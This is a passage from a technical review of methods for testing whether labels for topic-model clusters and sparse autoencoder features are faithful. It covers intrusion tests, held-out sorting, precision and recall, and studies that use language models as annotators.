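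Language models now often replace the participants. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) reports word intrusion results and coherence ratings from language models for three collections. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, so they agree only in part about which topic models are coherent. For topic models with 320 topics, average intrusion accuracy ranged from 50 to 65 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Using language models makes the test practical for thousands of topics, but it still measures only how well a topic's words go together.

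### Good words with poor assignments

A topic's words can fit together well even if the model assigns the wrong documents to it. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) raises this objection to both ratings and word intrusion, which measure how related a topic's words are but not how the topic relates to documents. The objection matters for descriptions because people often write a label from the top words and then use it to say what the documents are about.

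Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, built a deliberately poor model to show how large the gap can be. They used k-means to sort word embeddings into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a topic. To assign topics to a document, they averaged its word embeddings, measured the similarity of this average to each cluster, and scaled the similarities to sum to 1. Some of the resulting topics were very coherent, including one that began "river, creek, lake, rivers, dam".

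Bhatia and colleagues compared this model with LDA and three others on news articles from the Associated Press and on the British National Corpus, a mixed collection of books, journals, letters and pamphlets. They had people do topic intrusion for 100 documents from each collection, and scored the answers by topic log odds and by the share of people who found the intruder.

| | LDA, news | Word clusters, news | LDA, British National Corpus | Word clusters, British National Corpus |
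|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI of the topics | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Share who found the intruding topic | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Topic log odds | −0.78 | −0.12 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The word clusters had the highest NPMI of all five models, but people found the intruding topic much less often than with LDA. Guessing would find it a quarter of the time. For a news story about a judge's arrest on suspicion of drink-driving, the word-cluster model gave the most weight to a topic that began "suppliers, manufacturers, companies, importers". The label "suppliers and manufacturers" would fit that topic's words but would not help predict which documents have a high weight for it.

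Bhatia and colleagues also found a flaw in topic log odds, the measure that ranks the word clusters as the best model. The method that assigns documents to these clusters gives all 100 topics nearly the same weight, around 0.01. If a participant rejects a topic with a weight of 0.011 instead of the intruder with 0.010, the penalty is only log(0.010/0.011), or about −0.1. The score therefore stays close to its maximum of 0 even when everyone guesses. The share of people who find the intruder is a safer measure because it doesn't have this problem. It has a smaller weakness, which is that participants saw only the first three sentences of a document unless they asked for more, so some rejected topics that were relevant to a later part.

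A sensible group of documents can also have poor top words. In *Comparing Human-Perceived Cluster Characteristics through the Lens of CIPHE*, Eklund, Forsman and Drewes studied 21 clusters of news articles, Wikipedia biographies and Yelp reviews. In their CIPHE survey, participants could read ten documents from a cluster, name the group and mark any documents that did not fit. Other participants saw only keywords, including one intruder, and also named the group.

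A cluster of reviews of Reading Terminal Market, a food market in Philadelphia, scored lowest on word intrusion. Its keywords included "reading", "terminal", "market", "amish" and "like", because the keyword method had split the market's name into ordinary words. People shown the reviews easily saw what the cluster was about.

Keywords can also hide a property that the documents share. For a cluster of biographies of female writers, the keywords included "college", "family", "books", "work", "award" and "women". Eight people who saw only the keywords named the cluster "education", and only one mentioned women. Women were mentioned in eight of the names given by people who could read the biographies. Eklund and colleagues conclude that this second group understood the cluster to be about female writers, although most of the group's names left women out. Another cluster was about a terrorist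 threat to Taylor Swift's concerts, but its keywords, such as "tickets", "stadium" and "tour", suggested ordinary concert news. Across all the clusters, the two groups' answers to questions about features such as negative emotion and importance to society differed significantly in 31 of 63 comparisons.

These results support showing documents to whoever writes the description, but they don't make CIPHE a test of faithfulness. Its precision score is the share of the ten documents that participants think belong to the group as they understand it. Participants see only documents from the cluster, so a broad enough idea of the group gets a high score however the documents were grouped. This happened with the Yelp reviews that the clustering algorithm had assigned to no cluster. Most were about restaurants, so participants found them coherent, and these reviews scored higher than the cluster of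 reviews of vets.

### Tests that include the label

Ordinary word and topic intrusion tests can't show whether topics "represent what the researcher describes them as measuring" (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart 2021, *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*). Political scientists need to know this because they use topics to measure things like how often a senator talks about health care. Ying and colleagues looked at 20 recent articles that used topic models in three leading political science journals. Nineteen printed lists of topic words, but only five reported a further check, designed for the study, of what the topics meant.

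They therefore test the label itself. In label intrusion, a participant reads a document and sees four labels. Three belong to the topics with the highest weights for that document, and the participant must find the fourth, which belongs to another topic. In their other task, optimal label, the participant picks the label that best sums up the document. Only one of the four labels belongs to the document's highest-weighted topic. In both tasks the right answer comes from the model's assignments, so a label that misleads people about which documents go with a topic will lower the score.

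Ying and colleagues tested whether the tasks can be used to distinguish good labels from mediocre ones by writing two sets of labels for the same topics in US senators' Facebook posts. The researchers wrote the careful set after reading each topic's words and 50 typical posts, while research assistants wrote the cursory set from the words alone. The topic labeled "Student Loan/Debt" in the careful set was labeled "Economy" in the cursory set, and "Agriculture" was labeled "Farm Bill". The test posts were all about domestic policy, and the wrong labels came either from other domestic topics or from topics about foreign affairs and the military.

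| Share of correct answers | Careful labels | Cursory labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion, intruder from another domestic topic | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Label intrusion, intruder from a foreign or military topic | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Optimal label, all wrong labels domestic | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Optimal label, all wrong labels foreign or military | 96.4% | 91.8% |

Label intrusion could not distinguish the two sets of labels when the intruder came from a foreign or military topic, but with domestic intruders the careful labels scored 21 points higher. "Economy" is enough to separate a post about student debt from one about terrorism, but not from one about banking or government spending. A high score on such a test therefore means little unless some of the wrong labels belong to similar groups. Ying and colleagues had also chosen topics that all of them found coherent and had labelled most consistently,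 so the labels of an average topic would probably do worse.

In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied a similar multiple-choice test to labels written by a language model. They clustered 15,000 papers in each of four fields by their embeddings. GPT-4 labelled each cluster from twelve characteristic terms, the names of the three most common journals or conferences, and the titles of three highly cited papers. An annotator saw the journals and titles along with four labels, and chose the label that fitted best. The three wrong labels came from random other clusters in the same field.

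For 50 clusters per field, the annotators picked the right label 78 per cent of the time in plant biology, 82 in cancer research, 82 in psychology and 90 in artificial intelligence. When a plain list of the twelve terms replaced the written label, they were right 70, 90, 94 and 92 per cent of the time. Murray and colleagues conclude that the written labels identify clusters about as well as the lists and are easier to read.

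The test is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the annotators saw the same titles and journals that GPT-4 had used to write the label. They were checking whether the label summarised those titles and journals. Suppose a cluster contains 200 papers on how plants respond to drought, but its three most cited papers all concern one hormone. GPT-4 might name the cluster after the hormone, and an annotator who sees those three titles would confidently choose that label, though neither would have learned anything about the other 197 papers.

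When Murray and colleagues gave the model only the titles, it often wrote labels that were too vague, and in most cases they examined, the titles did not represent the cluster. In one cancer cluster, cardiology terms were common, but the most cited papers did not contain them. A label that mentioned cardiology would have described the cluster more accurately but might have looked wrong to an annotator. Showing annotators other papers from the same cluster would fix this problem with almost no extra work.

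The annotators, who were members of the research team, reported that when they used the lists of terms, they mostly looked for words that also appeared in the titles. Their example is "abscisic", from the name of a plant hormone, which appears in two of the three titles, the list of terms and the written label. Someone who knew no botany could get the right answer by matching that word.

### Features that people recognise without a description

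Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder feature by how well its description predicts its activity. A low score can mean either that the feature has no clear theme or that the describer missed the theme. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) returned to intrusion tests to separate these two cases.

They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model. Each item had four short texts that activate a feature and an intruder that activates some other feature but not that one. The four activating texts all came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. They highlighted the tokens on which the feature was active, and random tokens in the intruder. The participant had to find the intruder, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly.

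Paulo and Belrose did the human version of the test themselves. On 56 features they found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, rising to 78 per cent for the strongest activations. Their accuracy was over 80 per cent on a third of the features and under 30 per cent on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and the rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features. The model mostly scored somewhat lower than the people, which is reassuring because a model that did much better might be using patterns that people can't see.

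The two participants were experienced researchers, so they were not typical, and the random highlighting may have made the task easier. In the four real examples, the highlighted tokens matter to the feature, while in the intruder they may be words that no one would have a reason to highlight. A participant could therefore spot the intruder because its highlighting looked arbitrary, without understanding what the other four examples had in common. Highlighting the intruder's tokens where a different feature is active would remove that clue.

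In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but one at a different strength. When four came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51 per cent of the time. This suggests that strong and weak activations of the same feature often look different, so a description written only from the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones.

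Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. They reject the assumption, which most evaluations rely on, that a clear meaning must fit into a short sentence. Many people can recognise a friend's handwriting but would struggle to describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. A feature might also be easier to recognise than to describe, in which case a low score for its description would not be evidence that the feature is meaningless.

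Such features may exist, but the experiment shows only that people can do the task without being given a description. They may still have put one into words for themselves, such as "the others are all about dates". Stronger evidence would be a set of features for which people reliably find the intruder but several good describers, given plenty of exemplars, all fail to write a sentence that predicts the activations. Paulo and Belrose report that human intrusion scores correlated at only 0.50 with a score for how well a model could use a description to tell which texts activate the feature. That is consistent with features of this kind, but it could also mean that the describer did a poor job on some features.

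Intrusion tests are most useful alongside a test of the label. If people can't find the intruder, rewriting the label may not help, because the group may have no theme visible in what they were shown. If they find it easily but the label predicts badly, the label is the first thing to suspect. A high intrusion score alone can't support any particular label, since it shows only that the members share something the intruder lacks. The two BERT clusters of decimal numbers from the previous section, one of percentages and one of sums of money, would both pass with a colour or a verb as the intruder, even if their labels were swapped.

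## Testing a description on held-out assignments

Testing a description on unseen items is straightforward, but the score means little unless it is clear what the describer and the reader saw. Published tests often relax at least one condition, which can make the description look better than it is.

### Separating the describer from the reader

Before anyone writes a description, the experimenter randomly splits the items with recorded assignments into two parts. Everything the describer sees has to come from the first part, and the second is held out. Clustering software usually computes keywords from every member of a cluster, so a describer given these keywords has indirectly seen the held-out items. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If five newspapers print the same agency story, copies may end up in both parts, and a label that merely names the story will seem to generalise.

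A fresh reader, who never sees the exemplars, then receives the descriptions in random order and picks one for each held-out item, shown one at a time. A language model counts as fresh if its prompt contains only the descriptions and the item. The annotators in the study by Murray and colleagues were not fresh readers, because they chose among labels while looking at the same titles GPT-4 had used to write the correct label.

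The reader can judge whether each description fits an item, yes or no, instead of choosing one description. This takes more judgements, but it can show that an item fits several descriptions or none, which a forced choice hides. In a forced choice, the reader can also pick a vague description just because the others are clearly wrong.

With k-means, the held-out items will usually have helped to place the cluster centres. This doesn't invalidate the test, because the description is supposed to fit the existing grouping. To check whether the description also fits next year's articles, a researcher can assign each one to its nearest existing centre and test the description on them. The test is of little use for GoalEx, because its descriptions determine the assignments.

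### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader sorts 200 held-out items using the descriptions of three clusters, A, B and C.

| Recorded cluster | Reader chose A | Reader chose B | Reader chose C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 112 | 46 | 42 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of items that the reader put in the recorded cluster. Here it is (90 + 36 + 36)/200, or 0.81.

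Recall, the share of a cluster's items that the reader assigned to it, is 90/100 = 0.90 for A, 36/60 = 0.60 for B and 36/40 = 0.90 for C. Precision, the share of the items assigned to a cluster that belong there, is 90/112 = 0.80 for A, 36/46 = 0.78 for B and 36/42 = 0.86 for C. The overall accuracy does not show that the reader missed 24 of B's 60 items and put 20 of them in A because A's description seemed to fit better.

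A reader who answered "A" every time would still be right for half of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the accuracy and pₑ is the agreement to expect from a reader who makes the same number of choices for each cluster but distributes them at random. To get pₑ, multiply each cluster's share of the items by its share of the choices, and add up the results: 0.50 × 0.56 + 0.30 × 0.23 + 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.391. Kappa is then (0.81 − 0.391)/(1 − 0.391), or about 0.69. The reader who always says "A" gets a kappa of 0.

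Precision depends on how many items from each cluster are in the test. Suppose the experimenter had held out 100 items from every cluster and the reader had made errors at the same rates. Recall would not change, but A's precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.70, because there would be more B items to mistake for A. A precision measured on a balanced test set therefore doesn't apply to a collection where the clusters differ greatly in size.

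Scores are also less certain for small clusters. With 60 items, a recall of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.06, so B's true recall could plausibly be from 0.48 to 0.72. Sixty items are enough to show that B's description does worse than A's, but not to choose between two versions of B's description that score 0.60 and 0.66.

A simple control is to rotate the descriptions among the clusters, so that A's description is given to B, B's to C and C's to A. If the reader relies on the descriptions, it will match each item to the same wording as before, and nearly all its choices will be wrong. Only 20 items from B, 2 from C and 2 from A would count as correct, for an accuracy of 24/200, or 0.12, and a kappa of about −0.29. If accuracy instead stays near 0.81, the reader must be using something else, such as the order of the options.

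### Bad wording or an incoherent cluster

B's recall of 0.60 may mean that the description left out what B's members share, or that they share nothing a reader could recognise. To help distinguish these explanations, a second reader sorts the same held-out items using the exemplars that the describer saw, each marked A, B or C, instead of the descriptions.

If the second reader finds 51 of the 60 items in B, a recall of 0.85, the exemplars clearly contain a usable pattern that the description didn't convey, so a better description may well be possible. If the second reader finds only 37, rewriting the description from the same exemplars is unlikely to help much. The cluster may be incoherent, the exemplars may be unrepresentative, or the grouping may depend on something the items don't show, as when an algorithm clusters papers by their references and the reader sees only abstracts.

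It helps to compare the two readers item by item. In the first case, the difference of 15 might come from 17 items that only the second reader placed correctly and 2 that only the first did. Reading those 17 items is probably the quickest way to find out what the description lacks.

The reader with descriptions can also do better than the reader with exemplars if the describer worked from statistics or from hundreds of members while the exemplar reader saw only ten. For a fair comparison, the descriptions should be based on the same evidence that the exemplar reader sees.

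Even when exemplars score well, there may be no short description that scores as well, because a group may be easier to recognise than to describe. Paulo and Belrose suggested this about sparse autoencoder features.

### People as describers and readers

Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) had people infer a category from part of a topic and then apply it to other documents. Their method, ProxAnn, follows social scientists' practice of developing categories from some texts and then coding the rest.

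Each participant worked on one topic, in three steps:

- In the label step, the participant read seven exemplar documents and the topic's 15 most probable keywords, and wrote a label.
- In the fit step, the participant saw seven other documents one at a time and rated how well each fitted the label, from 1 ("No, it doesn't fit") to 5 ("Yes, it fits").
- In the rank step, the participant put those seven documents in order, from the most to the least representative of the category.

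The seven evaluation documents covered the whole range of the topic's weights, and one had a weight near zero. If the participant's category matched the topic, documents with higher weights should have received higher ratings and ranks.

To choose the exemplars, Hoyle and colleagues sorted the documents by weight, found the point where the curve of weights bends most sharply, and sampled from the documents above it, favouring higher weights. They did not take only the documents with the highest weights because these can suggest too narrow a category, such as "banning AR-15s" instead of "gun control".

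They used 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. On each collection they compared three models with 50 topics each: MALLET, an implementation of latent Dirichlet allocation; CTM, a neural topic model that uses text embeddings; and BERTopic, which clusters embeddings. They tested eight topics per model and collection, 48 in all. They recruited at least four people per topic, and at least three remained after they removed careless participants.

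The researchers measured agreement among participants with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, they also ran a pilot with six clusters made from Wikipedia's own categories, where the correct theme was known to be clear.

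| Average agreement between participants (alpha) | Fit step | Rank step |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, MALLET | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia, CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia, BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Bills, MALLET | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Bills, CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bills, BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Clusters from Wikipedia's own categories | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The high values in the last row suggest that the task is clear, so the lower values elsewhere probably reflect the topics. Each participant applied their own label, so alpha falls both when participants infer different categories and when they apply the same category differently.

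Hoyle and colleagues advise against using alpha to compare models. Alpha can be low when nearly all documents get the same rating, even though people hardly disagree. Kappa has the same weakness. Suppose two people each accept 95 of 100 documents, and 90 of those documents are accepted by both. They agree on 90 per cent of the documents, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 per cent by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is slightly negative.

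The study measured agreement with the topic model using Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings of the same items. Tau is the share of pairs that both orderings rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Seven documents make 21 pairs, so if 16 match and 5 don't, tau is 11/21, or about 0.52. On the Wikipedia articles, participants agreed more with one another than with the models. Their ratings correlated most strongly with MALLET's weights, then CTM's, then BERTopic's, and for several BERTopic topics the correlation was negative.

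BERTopic did better when Hoyle and colleagues converted both the model's weights and the participants' ratings to yes or no. They counted a document as relevant for the model if the topic was its most probable one, and for a participant if the rating was 4 or 5. BERTopic is built to assign documents to clusters, and its graded weights are an approximation added afterwards. A description of a BERTopic cluster might therefore do well in a test that uses cluster membership and badly in one that uses the weights.

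ProxAnn comes close to the held-out protocol but differs from it in two ways. The keywords come from the topic as a whole, and the same person writes and applies each label. Participants remembered the exemplars and could look at them again in the rank step, so someone could write the careless label "sports" and still sort the documents well because they had "American baseball players" in mind. The human scores are therefore evidence about the topics more than about the wording of the labels.

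### Language models in the same role

Hoyle and colleagues also had six language models do the task. The prompt for the fit step contains only the label and one document, so here the wording has to carry all the information. The score is not simply the model's answer but an average over the five possible ratings,

Σₛ s · p(s),

where p(s) is the probability that the model gives to rating s. If it gives 0.7 to a rating of 5 and 0.3 to a rating of 4, the score is 4.7.

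For the rank step, the model compares two documents at a time. It sees each pair in both orders because language models may favour whichever option comes first. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the 21 comparisons into one score per document. It assumes that document i beats document j with probability e^(sᵢ)/(e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)) and finds the scores s that best fit the results. The researchers ran the whole procedure five times, each time with a new label, and averaged the outcomes.

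To check whether a model could stand in for a participant, the researchers used the alternative annotator test, which another group had developed. It leaves out one person at a time and compares whether the model's answers or that person's are closer to those of the remaining people. This estimates how often the model is at least as good as a randomly chosen person. Since each participant had rated only seven documents, the researchers pooled participants into three artificial annotators with 168 documents each.

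On Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini was at least as good as a person in 56 per cent of cases for the fit step and 68 per cent for the rank step. On the bills, the figures were 65 and 71 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B did about equally well, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached only 22 per cent for the fit step on Wikipedia and 30 per cent on the bills. The better models passed the statistical test for single documents. The evidence was weaker for whole topics, partly because there were only a seventh as many cases.

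These results support using a capable model as the reader, but a high figure does not always mean that the model is accurate. The test compares the model with people, who agreed much less about the bills than about the Wikipedia articles. When people disagree a lot, a model can more easily match the group as closely as one of its members does. That may be why the models' figures for the fit step were higher on the bills, which need more background knowledge.

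One baseball topic illustrates how a label's wording can affect the way a reader scores an article. The participants, whose labels included "Former MLB players" and "American baseball league", all gave full marks to an article about Bobo Holloman, a little-known pitcher. GPT-4o mini had labelled the topic "Major League Baseball Players and Achievements" and gave the article only 3.2. The word "achievements" may well have caused the difference, since the model's scores for the articles outside baseball nearly matched the human ones.

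Rank correlations can also make a good match look poor. For a topic on alcohol taxes, GPT-4o mini and the participants gave similar scores to all seven bills, yet tau was only 0.48. The participants had rated five of the bills between 4.75 and 5, so tiny differences decided their order. Anyone using tau should check the scores themselves before concluding from a low value that a reader has misunderstood a label.

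### How well NPMI tracks the human results

Hoyle and colleagues also ranked the topics by the tau between participants' scores and each topic's weights. They then used tau to measure how closely other ways of scoring the topics reproduced this ranking, including NPMI, which is based on how often a topic's keywords occur together.

| Agreement with the human ranking of topics | Wikipedia, fit | Bills, fit | Wikipedia, rank | Bills, rank |
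|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One participant compared with the others | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

NPMI was unrelated to the human ranking. The language models were clearly better, but their correlations were modest, as were those of individual participants. On the bills, one person's results barely predicted everyone else's. Seven documents are probably too few to rank single topics reliably. When the researchers used yes-or-no assignments instead of weights, GPT-4o mini's agreement in the fit step rose to about 0.6 on both collections, while NPMI's stayed close to zero.

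### When people agree with one another but not with the clusters

ProxAnn produces two kinds of agreement for every topic, and comparing them gives a rough diagnosis. If participants disagree with one another, the topic is probably too broad or mixes several themes. One BERTopic topic from the bills had the keywords "student", "school" and "education", and an alpha of −0.16. Participants' labels for it ranged from "K-12 federal education legislation" to "High School Student Initiative". A bill on student loan repayment fits a general education theme but not a category limited to schools, so these participants were unlikely to rate it alike.

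If participants agree with one another but not with the assignments, Hoyle and colleagues suspect that the clustering is at fault. Their example is a BERTopic topic about breeds of horses and dogs, on which participants agreed with an alpha of 0.72. They thought that an article about a racehorse fitted the topic well, but BERTopic had given it a weight of only 0.17. MALLET may also assign a document entirely to a topic it fits poorly, just because no other topic suits it better.

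This is the right conclusion for someone who wants to measure how often politicians discuss health care. That person can't use a cluster that doesn't match any category people can infer from it, whatever the reason for the mismatch.

Agreement among participants is less convincing when the aim is to find out how a model groups things, because they may all have seen the same obvious theme in the exemplars and missed the property that decides membership. In the newspaper archive described earlier, nearly everyone would describe the match-report cluster as "sports". They would agree that a profile of a tennis player fits, but the profile would not be in the cluster. This would not be a clustering error, because the clustering separates short match reports from other sports writing quite consistently.

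To tell these cases apart, one can give the describer some of the items that people accepted but the clustering left out, and ask how they differ from the cluster's members. If the new description predicts the assignments of further held-out items, the first description was at fault. If several describers try this and fail, the clustering is more likely to be at fault. The reader with labelled exemplars also helps here if the exemplars from other clusters include similar items, such as the tennis profile.

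### Sorting texts by their descriptions

When there are dozens of clusters, a language model can do all the sorting. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* to check the clusters found by their toolkit for analysing collections of text. The toolkit passes each text through Llama 3.3 70B, records which of about 61,000 labelled sparse autoencoder features the text activates, and groups texts that activate similar sets of features. A user who cares about tone, for example, can compare texts using only the features whose labels relate to tone.

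A language model describes all the clusters at once and is told to make every description different. For each cluster, it is given five central texts and five features that are more common inside the cluster than outside. A language model is then given only the descriptions and assigns each text to one of them. Jiang and colleagues define a cluster's accuracy as the share of its own texts that the model assigns back to it.

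They tried this on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which ordinary text embeddings grouped by subject. The cluster about costs and purchases kept 94 per cent of its texts, the one about counting objects kept 98 per cent, and the one about time, distance and speed kept 42 per cent. When the toolkit used only features related to step-by-step reasoning, it grouped the solutions by how they were written. The cluster described as "Procedural math solutions using transition words like 'First' and 'Then'" kept 75 per cent of its texts, and one about connecting words such as "so" and "since" kept 55 per cent.

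The reported accuracy is recall, and a vague description can have high recall. The model had to assign every text to a description, so it must have assigned 58 per cent of the solutions in the time cluster to other clusters' descriptions. "Math problems about counting quantities of objects" would fit many school problems, and the model may have assigned many of these solutions to it. That would lower the description's precision but leave its score at 98 per cent. Publishing the full table of recorded clusters against the model's choices would show whether this happened, and would need no further runs.

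Jiang and colleagues also don't describe holding out any texts. The model seems to later sort the same central texts that helped produce the labels, but there are only five per cluster, so this can't have raised the scores of large clusters by much. The list of distinctive features is a bigger concern, because it comes from comparing the whole cluster with everything outside it.

Across 50 clusters of requests to chatbots, the scores ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. "Recommending films similar to specific video games" kept all of its texts. "Simple 'What is the capital of' questions" seems clear but kept none, possibly because another cluster's description fitted the same questions at least as well. In a separate collection, "Abbreviated or Incomplete User Input" kept 0 per cent of its texts and "Extremely Brief and Ambiguous User Inputs" kept 33 per cent. A reader would struggle to tell these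 two descriptions apart, which is why some tests directly measure discrimination between similar clusters.

When the toolkit grouped film summaries by how they present their characters, the cluster described as "A group of people uniting for a common purpose" kept only 17 per cent of its texts. A second run with labelled examples could have shown whether the problem was the description or the cluster.

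Embeddings can replace the language model as the reader. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez matched papers with descriptions by comparing their embeddings, which takes little compute and is easy to repeat but ignores any part of a description that the embedding represents poorly. Their study also did not hold papers out. The median collection had 492 papers and five clusters, so when the describing model was given only ten papers per cluster, about nine tenths of the papers in a typical test were ones it had not been given. Its descriptions were then about as good as when it was given whole clusters, which suggests that testing on papers used to write the descriptions inflated the results only a little.

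Another of their measures, coverage, is the average similarity between each sentence in the collection and the description most similar to it. For clusters based on shared references, coverage was 0.41 for descriptions written from the search query alone and 0.45 for those written from papers sorted by cluster, although the second set recovered the clusters far better. Descriptions can therefore cover a field's subjects well even if they divide them up wrongly.

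Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also tested the groupings without using the recorded clusters. They sorted the papers by description and calculated modularity, which is the share of links that fall within groups minus the share expected if the links were random. The median was 0.10 for descriptions written from the query and 0.17 for those written from sorted papers. This test is useful because a clustering algorithm's exact borders are partly arbitrary. A description that puts a borderline paper in the neighbouring cluster scores lower on the adjusted Rand index even if the paper has nearly as many links there.

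### Why checking the members is not enough

A quicker check is to take some members of a cluster and see whether the description fits them. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Spectroscopy*, using clusters from Pythia-14M, a very small language model. The clusters were meant to group tokens that the model predicts for similar reasons. For each token in its context, they estimated how every attention head (a part of the model that carries information between tokens) would respond if that token counted slightly more in the training data. To do this, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the model's weights and recorded how the head's behaviour varied with the model's error on the token.

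The responses of all the heads form a vector. Gordon and colleagues computed 780,000 of these vectors and linked each one to its nearest neighbours. They then searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out, and found 510 clusters. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

Gordon and colleagues then drew 30 random members from each of 12 clusters and marked whether each member fit the cluster's theme, leaving unclear cases out of the score. Seven of the 12 clusters scored above 90 per cent. Three of these reached 29 out of 30, including one for the opening bracket before a multiple-choice option, as in "(a)". The lowest score was 15 out of 27, for a cluster of capital letters, often in names. They take these results as evidence that the clusters contain little noise and that the labels are broadly accurate.

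The check supports the first conclusion. For the labels, however, it measures only recall, which is the share of a cluster's members that fit the description. It doesn't measure how many of the tokens that fit the description are members, so the label "a token" would have scored 30 out of 30 for every cluster.

The list of clusters shows that many tokens outside a cluster fit its description. Gordon and colleagues give cluster 241 essentially the same description as cluster 316, which is for multiple-choice brackets. Cluster 492 is for the exponent 3 in polynomials, and cluster 459 is for the exponents 3 or 4. If someone gave cluster 492 the label of cluster 459 by mistake, checking 30 members would not reveal the error, because every exponent of 3 also fits "3 or 4". The cluster labeled "Prepositions" has 7,071 members, but 780,000 tokens from sources that include web pages, legal documents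 and scientific papers almost certainly contain many more prepositions. Some of the rest are in other clusters, and others are in none because the search left many tokens unassigned.

In an invented example, a label fits 97 per cent of a cluster's 200 members and 0.5 per cent of the other 779,800 tokens. It then fits 194 members and about 3,900 non-members, so its precision is 194/4,093, or roughly 0.05. About 19 of every 20 tokens that match the label are outside the cluster, but testing the label only on members would give a score of 97 per cent.

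Adding 30 random non-members to the check would not solve the problem. If 0.5 per cent of non-members fit the label, there is an 86 per cent chance that none of the 30 would, and the label would seem to separate members from non-members perfectly. A more informative test collects tokens that fit the description from the whole data set and looks up their cluster assignments. The share of these tokens that are in the cluster is a direct estimate of precision. A simple text search would find nearly all multiple-choice brackets, but for a label such as "capital letters in names", a language model would have to read a large sample to find matches.

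## Descriptions that are too broad, too narrow or shared by several clusters

A description can fail to identify a cluster because it also fits items outside the cluster, leaves out some of the members, or fits several clusters equally well. Suppose the newspaper archive has one cluster of short reports on professional matches and another of short reports on school matches. For the first cluster, "sports" is too broad because it also fits interviews and transfer news. "Professional football results" is too narrow if the cluster includes tennis and chess. "Short match reports" fits both clusters, so a reader can't use it to decide which one a new report belongs to.

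| Problem | Measure that exposes it | Items the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits outsiders | Precision | Non-members that fit the description |
| The description misses members | Recall | Members from every part of the cluster, including untypical ones |
| The description fits several clusters | Discrimination | Members of the most similar other clusters |

Most of the evidence on these problems comes from studies of sparse autoencoder features. One text can activate many features, whereas k-means puts it in exactly one cluster, so not every result applies to both.

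### Descriptions that also fit outsiders

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an early example of a description that is too broad. A feature is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" still scores highly under a common automatic method, because the score depends mostly on recall. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. They test the descriptions on sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, which are much more likely than random sentences to expose an error.

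*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) uses separate measures for different faults. For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activity on these with its activity on random texts. The score is |2p − 1|, where p is the share of pairs of one written and one random text in which the written text activates the feature more strongly. For two further measures, a language model rates how clearly natural texts express the described concept. Responsiveness is high if texts with the concept activate the feature more strongly than texts without it, and purity is high if the strongest activations come only from texts with the concept.

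One of their features is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts mostly writes about clothing. Responsiveness and purity were high, probably because few of the sampled natural texts mentioned a belt outside the expression, so the sample contained almost no counterexamples. Precision measured on natural text can therefore look good unless someone searches for non-members that fit the description.

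Even a perfect summary of a feature's exemplars can be too broad if the feature doesn't activate on similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure how often this happens. They collect 15 short texts that activate a feature, have GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it. The prompt contains the exemplars but no description, so a bad description can't lower the score. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

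A feature's sensitivity estimates what share of the texts that fit an ideal description of its exemplars would activate the feature. If the sensitivity is 0.5, half of the texts that fit the description don't activate the feature. For someone judging a description, sensitivity therefore corresponds to precision, although the name suggests recall.

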